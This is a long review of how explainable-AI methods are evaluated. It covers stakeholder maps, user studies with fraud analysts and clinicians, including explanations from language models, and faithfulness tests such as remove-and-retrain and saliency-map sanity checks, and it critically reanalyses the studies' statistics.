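**Measure.** Half the files contain wrong refusals and half contain sound ones, so a participant who guesses will be right 50% of the time, as will one who contests every refusal. The group should therefore also report results for each kind of file separately. If a notice merely made people more combative, they would contest more of both kinds. Wrong refusals presumably make up much less than half of real refusals, so the overall score wouldn't predict how often real applicants judge correctly.

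**Number of participants.** Suppose the group would consider the notice worthwhile if it raised correct judgments from 50% to 65%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (80% power), with a two-sided significance level of 5%. If each participant judges one file, the usual approximation for the number needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

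The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the significance level and the power. The group therefore needs about 334 people in total. To detect a rise to only 60%, it would need about 385 per arm. A two-arm study of the average size in health care has only about 17 people in each arm. By the same formula, a study that small has a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% only if the rise is to roughly 90% or more. If each participant judges several files, the group can recruit fewer people, but it has to allow for similarity among each person's answers.

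The group could add a third arm with a counterfactual notice, for example telling the applicant that she would have received the loan if her income had been $3,000 higher. Suresh and colleagues criticise such explanations for putting the burden on the applicant to change, instead of alerting her to something wrong with the decision. The notice might well do worse than the list of entries at helping an applicant contest a refusal, but it might do better at helping one who accepts the refusal and wants to succeed next year. Deciding how to act on the output is a different objective on the map, so it would need a different measure.

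If the notice raises the score to 65%, the group may conclude that it helps people who have recently been refused tell which refusals depend on a false entry, at least for this lender's model and for files like these. The group will not have shown that applicants would file a complaint, or that the lender would reverse its decision. To learn that, it would have to study the objective itself, for instance by following real applicants through the appeals process.

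It also has not shown anything about discrimination, which the map places in the same task as mistakes. An applicant may be able to spot a false debt in her own record, but she can hardly tell from one refusal that the model treats her neighbourhood unfairly. Detecting that would require comparing many applicants, and probably a different kind of explanation. The five tasks are therefore too coarse to use as a test design without further work.

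### Two other maps

The map in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) still groups stakeholders by role. Its five classes are users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who decide where to use a system) and regulators. Langer, Oster and colleagues drew 29 "desiderata", or things that stakeholders want, such as fairness, usability and accountability, from more than 100 papers and matched each with the classes most likely to want it. They assigned debugging to developers alone, the kind of assignment that Suresh and colleagues object to.

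Langer and colleagues acknowledge that the matches rest on little evidence. Most of the papers only claimed that explanations would help, and where a paper did not say who wanted something, the group decided mostly by common sense. For trust, they list 67 papers that connected it with explanations without investigating the connection. Of the eleven others that did investigate it, two found support, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

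Their more useful contribution to test design is a model of how an explanation is supposed to work. A method provides information, the information improves a person's understanding, and better understanding helps the person get what they want. Context affects how well the last two steps go. In the loan study, the model would be a reason to measure understanding as well as the final judgment. If the notice failed, the group could then see whether participants had misread it, or had understood it and still judged wrongly.

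Langer and colleagues also distinguish two ways a system can satisfy what people want from it. If they want fairness, the system satisfies them "substantially" by being fair and "epistemically" if they can tell whether it is fair. Explanations mainly contribute to epistemic satisfaction. A refused applicant may learn from a good notice that the lender made a mistake, but someone still has to correct it. A group that claims its explanations "improve fairness" should therefore say whether it measured fairness itself or people's ability to judge it.

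In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart describe four perspectives on why people need interpretability. From the algorithmic perspective, developers want better models. The business perspective covers companies, their users and regulators, who care about decisions, legal compliance and trust. From the scientific perspective, researchers want to learn about the world, and the social perspective covers society's interest in fairness and safety.

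Calderon and Reichart collected 14,676 papers on interpretability for language to see whether different stakeholders use different methods. They had a language model select the 2,009 relevant papers and label them. One of them checked 100 papers by hand and found over 90% of the labels correct for each property. They then compared research fields. In health care, 66.5% of papers used local explanations, which account for a single prediction. In neuroscience, 75% used global ones, which describe a model's general behaviour. Studies of how a model's internal parts work were about five times as common within language processing as outside it. They infer that people who don't develop models care less about how models work internally.

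The large differences between fields are weak evidence about needs, because a research field is a rough stand-in for a stakeholder. Researchers usually write the health care papers, and their choice of a local explanation doesn't reveal what patients want. What people use may also reflect convenience. Calderon and Reichart say that many researchers outside language processing choose methods for the wrong reason, because the methods are familiar and come with good software. Those researchers may likewise avoid methods that examine a model's internals because the tools are hard to use. Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, Calderon and Reichart want researchers to state who a method is for and what need it meets. This requires much less of researchers than the grid does, but it would at least give an evaluator something to test against.

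### Does a map lead to better tests?

Suresh and colleagues call their claim about evaluation "speculative". They showed that the map can describe published papers and gave short examples of how it might guide a study, but they did not run one. Direct evidence would come from a study that recruited participants by the cells of the grid and chose its task from the list, and whose results predicted what happened in real use better than those of an ordinary study, but such a study is hard to find.

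Papers that use the maps do so for other purposes. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) draws on the hierarchy of tasks, objectives and goals when discussing how to gather stakeholders' needs before selecting a method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, applies the desiderata of Langer and colleagues to clients, subcontractors, regulators and the public. The review leaves open who in construction should manage these desiderata and how to evaluate them.

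A more recent attempt to get from wants to tasks also stops short of a test. The authors of *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*

 consider existing lists of stakeholders' wants "largely descriptive". In their 2026 preprint, they arrange the wants in order of dependence, so that trust and accountability rest on more basic properties such as faithfulness. For the loan notice, this is a useful reminder that a list of the wrong three entries can't help anyone contest a refusal. But the "tasks" they derive are research programmes, such as defining measurable criteria for an effective explanation, and not operations that a participant could perform. They acknowledge that their scheme depends on expert judgment, allows several valid versions and lacks large-scale empirical validation.

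Without such evidence, the map by Suresh and colleagues is best used as a checklist. Going through it takes a few hours and can reveal that a study has the wrong participants or that a claim is too broad. Personal knowledge matters most for the loan study, but it is also the hardest part of the map to apply. Suresh and colleagues found it the most difficult kind of knowledge to define, and they note that experimenters may not be able to observe it easily. A recruiter can ask whether someone has been refused a loan, but two people who both say yes may have learned very different things from the experience.

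The map also has no rule for deciding what to test first. Nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 pairings, even before they are divided by task or field, and nobody will run 63 good studies for each application. Langer and colleagues offer a partial filter by asking whether what a stakeholder wants is morally and legally justifiable. In their example, a candidate asks why she scored badly on a hiring test, but a full answer might let later candidates game the test. A lender could raise the same objection to explaining its model. This filter can remove some goals, but it does not rank those that remain.

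Suresh and colleagues found papers in which explanations were meant to persuade the user, and left persuasion off their map because the company deploying the system imposes that aim on the stakeholder. This is a reasonable way to keep the map focused on what people want for themselves, but it hides a conflict that an evaluator needs to see. Langer and colleagues do include acceptance of the system, as something deployers want. A lender might be pleased with a notice that leads refused applicants to accept the decision and stop complaining, even if some of those decisions were wrong.

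Who draws the map therefore affects what the study will find. Suresh and colleagues warn that people in power tend to support goals that serve their own interests, and they urge researchers to examine their own backgrounds and involve people whose interests differ. They do not say how to settle disagreements between those people. The same notice could pass a lender's test and fail a consumer group's. If the lender draws the map, it may test whether the notice justifies its decisions, and measure how many applicants are satisfied with the reasons. A consumer group would more likely test whether the notice helps applicants contest decisions, and count the wrong refusals they catch.

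## The case for testing with the intended users at their own work

A lender and a consumer group could agree on who needs an explanation, and for what, and still not know whether a particular explanation helps. Some researchers argue that the way to find out is to try it with the people it is for, while they do their usual work. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, set out four requirements for such a test:

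- a real task that people will perform where the system is in use, with measures of success that represent the organisation's goals
- real data from that setting, including its mess and its complicated relationships between features
- real users who already do the job, and whose normal performance gives a realistic baseline
- a design that isolates the incremental utility of the explanation, meaning the improvement it adds beyond the data and the model's output alone, with enough observations to detect it

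The requirements on task, data and users concern ecological validity, while the requirement on design mostly concerns internal validity. Researchers can easily neglect the design requirement when they put all their effort into realism.

### Separating the explanation from the model

Amarasinghe and colleagues illustrate the design requirement with a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, who built Prescience, a system for anaesthetists. It uses operating-room sensors to predict hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) during surgery and, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, explains the risk factors behind each prediction. Five anaesthetists were better at detecting the risk of hypoxaemia in records of past operations with the system than without it.

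Amarasinghe and colleagues accept this as compelling evidence that the system could improve decisions. Their criticism is that the anaesthetists never saw the prediction without its explanation. Let D be the doctors' score with the patient data alone, M their score when they also see the model's prediction, and E their score when they see the explanation as well. Then

E − D = (M − D) + (E − M)

and only the last term is the incremental utility of the explanation. Suppose doctors score 60 alone and 75 with the whole system. If they would have scored 75 with the bare prediction, the explanation added nothing. If they would have scored 65, it added ten points, and if they would have scored 80, it did harm. A study that measures only D and E can't distinguish these cases.

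A hospital deciding whether to buy the whole package may only need E − D. The missing condition matters when someone credits the explanation for the result or pays extra for it.

### The first fraud study

Jesus, Bento and colleagues included the missing condition in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). They worked with an online retailer whose fraud model, a large collection of decision trees, scores every transaction. The retailer automatically approves orders with low scores and declines those with high ones. Human analysts review the orders in between, where the model is least certain.

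Three professional analysts, all experienced users of the system, took part. They first reviewed 200 transactions with only the order details and customer history, then another 200 with the model's score, and finally 300 with the score and an explanation from each of three feature-attribution methods: LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it. The researchers chose the transactions so that about half were fraudulent.

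| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

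Analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. The score made them about a quarter faster but reduced their accuracy to roughly chance. With explanations, they recovered 5.5 to 8.7 of the 11 points they had lost. The top row shows that analysts might have done better without the model. If the study had included only the last four rows, it would have looked like a modest success for explanations.

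The gain from explanations is less certain than the table suggests. Jesus and colleagues used a lenient significance level of 10%. The drop from data alone to data and score was significant at that level (p = 0.08), but none of the improvements from adding explanations to the score was. They had planned the sample size to detect a difference of 15 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of half that size. For SHAP, the reported percentages imply a 90% interval of roughly 1 to 16 points, before correcting for the number of comparisons. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues did not report it as such.

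The share of fraudulent transactions also differed slightly between conditions. The published rates are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 transactions when analysts saw only the data, and 104 among 196 when they also saw the score. Because the analysts approved most orders, a sample with more fraud lowered their accuracy even if they judged orders the same way. If half of each sample had been fraudulent, accuracy would have dropped by about 7 points instead of 11.

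### Measuring what the retailer loses

Amarasinghe and colleagues, whose group included four of the earlier authors, repeated the experiment with the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods. They thought two features of the first study had made it unrealistic. Half of the orders in that study were fraudulent, compared with only about 15% of the orders analysts normally review. The study also measured accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equal, whereas a retailer loses more from a missed fraud than from wrongly declining an order of the same value, and more from a mistake on a large order than on a small one.

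Their replacement for accuracy was Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through the analysts' mistakes:

PDR = Σᵢ [Dᵢ(β + δλ) + Mᵢα]vᵢ / Σᵢ Lᵢ(1 + λ)vᵢ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| vᵢ | Dollar value of transaction i | From the records |
| Lᵢ | 1 if the transaction is legitimate, otherwise 0 | From the records |
| Dᵢ | 1 if the analyst declines a legitimate transaction, otherwise 0 | Observed |
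| Mᵢ | 1 if the analyst approves a fraudulent one, otherwise 0 | Observed |
| λ | Customer's expected future business, as a multiple of this transaction | 3 |
| β | Probability that a wrongly declined customer abandons the purchase | 0.5 |
| δ | Probability that a wrongly declined customer takes future business elsewhere | 0.1 |
| α | Cost of a missed fraud, as a multiple of the transaction | 3 (printed as −3, because it is a loss) |

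With these values, wrongly declining a $100 order costs the retailer $80 and missing a $100 fraud costs $300. Approving a legitimate $100 order is worth $400, including the customer's future business.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben each review the same ten orders. Eight are legitimate orders of $100 each, and the other two are fraudulent orders of $100 and $400. Ana catches both frauds but also declines two legitimate orders. Ben approves everything. Both have an accuracy of 80%, and the possible revenue is 8 × $100 = $800.

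- Ana's regret is (2 × $80) / $3,200 = 5%.
- Ben's regret is 3 × ($100 + $400) / $3,200 ≈ 47%.

If both frauds had been worth $100, Ben's regret would have been about 19%, so most of his loss comes from one expensive order.

The second study also let analysts escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can in their real work. The researchers assumed that the colleague would always decide correctly but would need ten minutes. If Ben had escalated the $400 order, his regret would have fallen to about 9%.

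### The second fraud study

The analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. Five conditions matched those of the first study, and the other two were placebos. In one placebo, the explanation listed available features chosen at random. In the other, it listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. The placebos tested whether any benefit came from an explanation's content or merely from its presence on the screen, which might prompt an analyst to think harder.

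| What the analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP (SHAP for tree models) | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
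| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time, analysts with the score decided about 28 seconds faster and were more accurate (p = 0.03). If the mean times include the ten-minute penalty, as the paper's description suggests, about 22 of those 28 seconds came from fewer escalations. Regret hardly changed, because most of the mistakes the score prevented were declined legitimate orders, which are the cheaper kind.

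Amarasinghe and colleagues found that no explanation method significantly changed regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with showing analysts the score alone. After allowing for differences between analysts, TreeSHAP slowed them by about 16 seconds per decision and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Placebo explanations produced similar regret and accuracy to the real ones.

The LIME condition had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret. Neither difference was significant, but the choice of measure could have determined which condition looked best. Accuracy is a poor measure here because an analyst who approved every order would score 85%, higher than any condition in the table.

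Self-reports would also have been misleading. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, yet they escalated about as many orders with either. They rated the placebos low for information quality, so they could recognise a poor explanation, but their decisions were not significantly worse with one.

The small sample limits what this null result can show. With 15% fraud, each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders, and those orders largely determine regret. The share of frauds that analysts caught was 11 percentage points lower with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, with a rough 90% interval from 24 points lower to 2 points higher. The data therefore provide little evidence that explanations helped analysts catch fraud, but they can't rule out substantial harm. Amarasinghe and colleagues report statistical power only for decision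 time, and it was almost 70% for comparing explanations with the score. They also varied the assumed costs in the PDR formula over a wide range and found no significant differences between conditions.

### Why the results changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions "drastically different" from those of the first study and attribute the change to experimental design. The two studies' findings on explanations differ less than this suggests, since neither found a statistically significant improvement over the score alone. The score itself, however, reduced accuracy in the first study and increased it in the second.

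The new measure cannot explain that reversal, because accuracy itself moved in opposite directions. The fraud rate is a more plausible cause. Part of its effect is arithmetic, which one can check by applying the first study's error rates to a sample with 15% fraud.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy in 2021 | 2021 error rates at 15% fraud | Accuracy in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
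| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

The adjustment removes one of the main findings of the first study, that analysts were most accurate with data alone. It also brings four of the five conditions to within about three points of the later results. But the data-and-score condition still comes last, ten points below its 2022 value, so the adjustment does not explain the reversal.

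The fraud rate could also have changed how the analysts behaved. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect little fraud may perform worse on a sample that is half fraudulent. That would help explain why analysts missed so many frauds in the first study, though it is less clear why the score would have made their performance worse. The option to escalate might have mattered too, because the researchers counted every escalated order as correct. The analysts may also have become better at using the score because they had done the experiment before. Finally, the puzzling result could be due to chance, since it rests on 196 decisions.

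The two studies cannot separate these explanations because the researchers changed other conditions along with the fraud rate. To isolate the effect of the fraud rate, they would have had to give analysts samples with 15% and 50% fraud under otherwise identical conditions.

Both studies also presented the conditions in a fixed order, with data first, then the score, then explanations, so improvement from practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the later conditions. In the second study, TreeSHAP was the first explanation method and the placebos came last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts were faster with the random features than with TreeSHAP because by then they had learned to ignore explanations.

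The second study is still the better guide for this retailer because its fraud rate, response options and costs are closer to the retailer's own. It is weaker evidence for the general claim that small departures from realism reverse results.

### Trials with clinicians

Several medical trials that included a condition with the model's output alone had results similar to those of the second fraud study. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The second increase was not significant, even though the surgeons saw the explanation last and so had another chance to reconsider.

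In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for patient cases. Seeing the AI's suggestion changed their prescriptions, but adding a simple list of important features did not change them further. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were also did not match how much the explanations influenced them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from a 2024 experiment with dermatologists and again found no improvement from explanations over AI advice alone.

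*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people more likely to follow the advice will make them more accurate, including an explanation that would also have led them to accept bad advice.

These trials mostly tested highlighted images or lists of features. A language model can instead set out its reasoning in prose, which a doctor can compare with her own knowledge. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one image. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with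 one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought).

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone, against no AI | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five possible diagnoses, against no AI | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
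| Chain of thought, against no AI | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Chain of thought, against diagnosis alone | +7.2 points | 0.3 to 14.2 |

Only the last row bears on incremental utility, and it is the most encouraging result among these trials. But GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not, so radiologists in the chain-of-thought group received better advice as well as an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage for the chain of thought. When they kept only the cases on which the model was equally accurate in every format, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the explanation had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

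They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice when the model is wrong. Their data support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. These percentages come from partly different cases, so they are not strictly comparable.

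A cleaner trial would show both groups the same diagnosis and give only one of them the reasoning. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends holding predictions constant where feasible. This is harder with a chain of thought than with a heatmap because the reasoning is part of how the model reaches its diagnosis. The researchers could generate the diagnosis and reasoning together, then hide the reasoning from one group.

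Other researchers still leave out the comparison that Lundberg's study lacked. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians who work in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with cited passages from medical sources and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group saw the model's answer without the cited passages, and every physician had a second look at the question, so the design can't show what the passages contributed. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

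The study is more informative about how the physicians used the advice. In 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and the model then gave a wrong one. Physicians who judged that none of the citations supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. This pattern is worrying because the citations are meant to help doctors check the model. However, the physicians rated the citations after seeing the answer, so those already persuaded by it might have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues propose varying the quality of the citations and the correctness of the answer separately, which would show whether the citations led physicians to abandon correct answers.

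Some evidence suggests that using real clinicians in such trials matters. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin conditions in which Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation, some from language models. Lay participants relied on the AI too much when they saw these explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A trial with lay people alone would have exaggerated the risk of doctors relying too much on the AI.

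The choice of measure can matter as much in a hospital as it did for the retailer. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that a model's predictions helped clinicians estimate prognosis more accurately but did not change their key decisions about palliative care referral and advance care planning. The clinicians had not seen explanations, but a trial of explanations that measured only prognostic accuracy could likewise miss that decisions had not changed.

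Most of these trials meet the requirement for real users better than the requirement for a real task. The radiologists worked on published cases with no time limit, and the dermatology physicians answered exam questions. Spitzer and colleagues say that establishing ecological validity in routine care would require field experiments.

### The cost, and the shortage of experts

Such studies are often less expensive than they sound, although the usual objection is that experts are too expensive and too few. Based on the mean times in the second fraud study, all 3,500 decisions would have taken about 45 hours, or 15 hours per analyst, excluding the notional penalties for escalation. Chanda and colleagues recruited physicians by email for sessions of 20 to 30 minutes each, or about 15 to 23 hours across all participants. Access is probably the greater obstacle, because few research groups have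 a partner like the retailer, which had to share its records and its working model.

The shortage of experts is a more serious problem, and collecting more decisions from the same people does not solve it. Suppose an explanation affects some analysts more than others. The variance of the estimated average effect is then approximately

s² / J + w² / N

where s is the standard deviation of the effect between analysts, J is the number of analysts, w reflects the variation between decisions and N is the number of decisions. A larger N shrinks only the second term. If the slowdown from an explanation varied between analysts with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, a study with three analysts would have a standard error of at least 5.8 seconds. The 90% interval would extend about 17 seconds either side of the estimate, which is more than the slowdown in the second fraud study. With 30 analysts,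 the minimum would fall to about 3 seconds either side.

This matters for claims about fraud analysts in general. For a claim about this retailer, the first term disappears, because the three participants were all the analysts available for the job. A small study can therefore be useful to the organisation that hosts it, as long as nobody presents the result as a finding about analysts everywhere.

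Researchers can also improve small studies with little extra work. They could randomly mix the conditions within each session instead of presenting them in blocks, so that practice affects all of them equally. The placebo explanations take only the analysts' time, and they protect against crediting a method for an effect that any list of features would have had.

A longer trial would address a problem that the analysts raised in interviews. Unlike their normal work, the experiment gave them no feedback on their mistakes and no seasonal changes in priorities from their managers. One analyst found it less stressful than real reviewing, and at least some checked the explanations more carefully than they might have on a working day, which could account for part of the slowdown. With feedback, they might have learned which explanations to use and which to skip. Testing this on live orders would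 take little extra labour, since the retailer already pays the analysts to review them, but it would mean experimenting with real customers' purchases.

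## The case for checking the explanation before the user

A trial on live orders could show that fraud analysts work better with an explanation, but it couldn't show that the explanation is true. The analysts might do better with a list of features even if those features had little to do with how the model scored the order. Researchers who favour functionally grounded evaluation argue that someone has to check explanations against the model, and that measuring users' performance can't replace that check.

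### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. Researchers often confuse the two, but an explanation can have one without the other. For example, a second network trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing reasons for the first model's outputs, but those reasons may have nothing to do with how the first model reached them.

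Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show why success with users is not evidence of faithfulness. The system highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to the model's answer. In fact, it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they tend to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Their performance improves even though the highlights never reflect what the model did. Any tendency for explanations to look more convincing when the model is right will have some of this effect.

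The example is contrived, since a system that could detect wrong answers might as well display a warning, but it illustrates a practical risk. If a hospital updated its model and the correlation disappeared, the highlights would no longer be a valid cue, in Brunswik's sense, and the doctors could not have known this from the original trial.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because someone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against human-labelled correct answers, because an explanation of a wrong prediction has to describe what the model did, not what it should have done.

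### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading explanations could make people trust a bad model. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted it to use were earlier spells in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

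Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, and were asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Share who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
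| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little. The headline claim that the last explanation made trust 9.8 times more likely seems to depend on a single student who trusted the model after seeing its rules. Still, the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. If Lakkaraju and Bastani had judged the explanations by how much trust they produced, the most misleading one would have scored highest.

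The experiment also shows that careless functional tests can mislead. All three explanations scored almost perfectly on the functional measure in the table's second column, usually called fidelity. This was possible because race and gender are correlated with other facts about defendants. In the extreme case, suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ always have the same value. A model that uses only x₂ and an explanation that mentions only x₁ will agree on every record, so agreement can't reveal the mistake. To find it, a researcher would have to change x₂ alone and see whether the model's output changes.

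### Removing the important inputs

Most tests of feature attribution make changes of this kind. The researcher removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes two common versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the top-ranked inputs are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs remain:

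comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives to its prediction, and r is the set of top-ranked inputs. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.90 probability of pneumonia, and the explanation highlights fever and a cough. If removing those two inputs lowers the probability to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. If the probability is 0.80 when the record contains only those two inputs, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so this explanation looks good.

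These tests assume that each input contributes to the prediction independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as one of three assumptions behind existing tests, but they don't endorse it. A model might predict pneumonia if a patient has either a fever or an abnormal chest sound. For a patient with both, removing either one doesn't change the prediction, so a test that removes inputs one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

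The tests also assume that the model responds normally to altered inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an image with blanked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the pixels were informative or because the image is unfamiliar. Their solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), is to delete the supposedly important pixels from all the images, train new models on the result, and measure how far accuracy falls. By this measure, the basic attribution methods they tested were no better than choosing pixels at random.

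Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the new model isn't the one that needed explaining and can learn to use information that the original ignored. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the procedure is persistently biased towards blurry attributions, so a method could improve its score by blurring its attributions.

Language models have the same difficulty with unnatural inputs, since a sentence with its key words deleted is rarely a normal sentence. Attribution methods for these models are also hard to compare fairly, because one may give high scores to a few words while another spreads them over half the text. A test that removes words according to their scores can then remove more information for one method than for another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes correcting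 the scores for the expected loss of information.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the requirement for natural inputs in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution counts as faithful only for a stated family of changes to the input. Its scores must predict the effects of those changes within a set tolerance, and the model must have encountered such changes in training. If the changes are word deletions, for example, developers should have trained the model on text with words missing. The definition is clear and testable, but it is of little use to a hospital that has already bought a model trained in the ordinary way.

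This requirement is close to ecological validity. A functional test has no participants, but its materials can represent the model's real inputs well or badly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from sparse autoencoders. Researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature linked to a model's refusals, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Testing on chats alone would have supported too broad a claim about the feature.

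### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead of the input. Saliency maps are attributions for images, usually drawn as highlighted pixels. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting from the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. Since the weights contain what the model has learned, a map that stays the same can't be explaining it. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network to memorise them, and compared its maps with the original network's.

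Simple gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that produces sharper pictures by discarding negative values as it computes the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using any model. Presumably nobody had noticed the failure by eye because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird".

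The test assumes that the right explanation for a random network should look different from the one for a trained network. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that this depends on the task. In a standard set of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit, so a reasonable map would highlight it for either network. They added a random shape to some images and trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now highlighted the relevant object for each model and produced a clearly different map for a random network.

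Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The test gives higher scores to maps that change more, so a method that produces uninformative noise scores extremely well. Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of a network's behaviour in place. In one network with connections that skip over layers, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were still correlated, so a faithful map should also stay similar. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation clearly beat simple gradients in a test that covered parts of the image, which reverses their ranking in the randomisation test.

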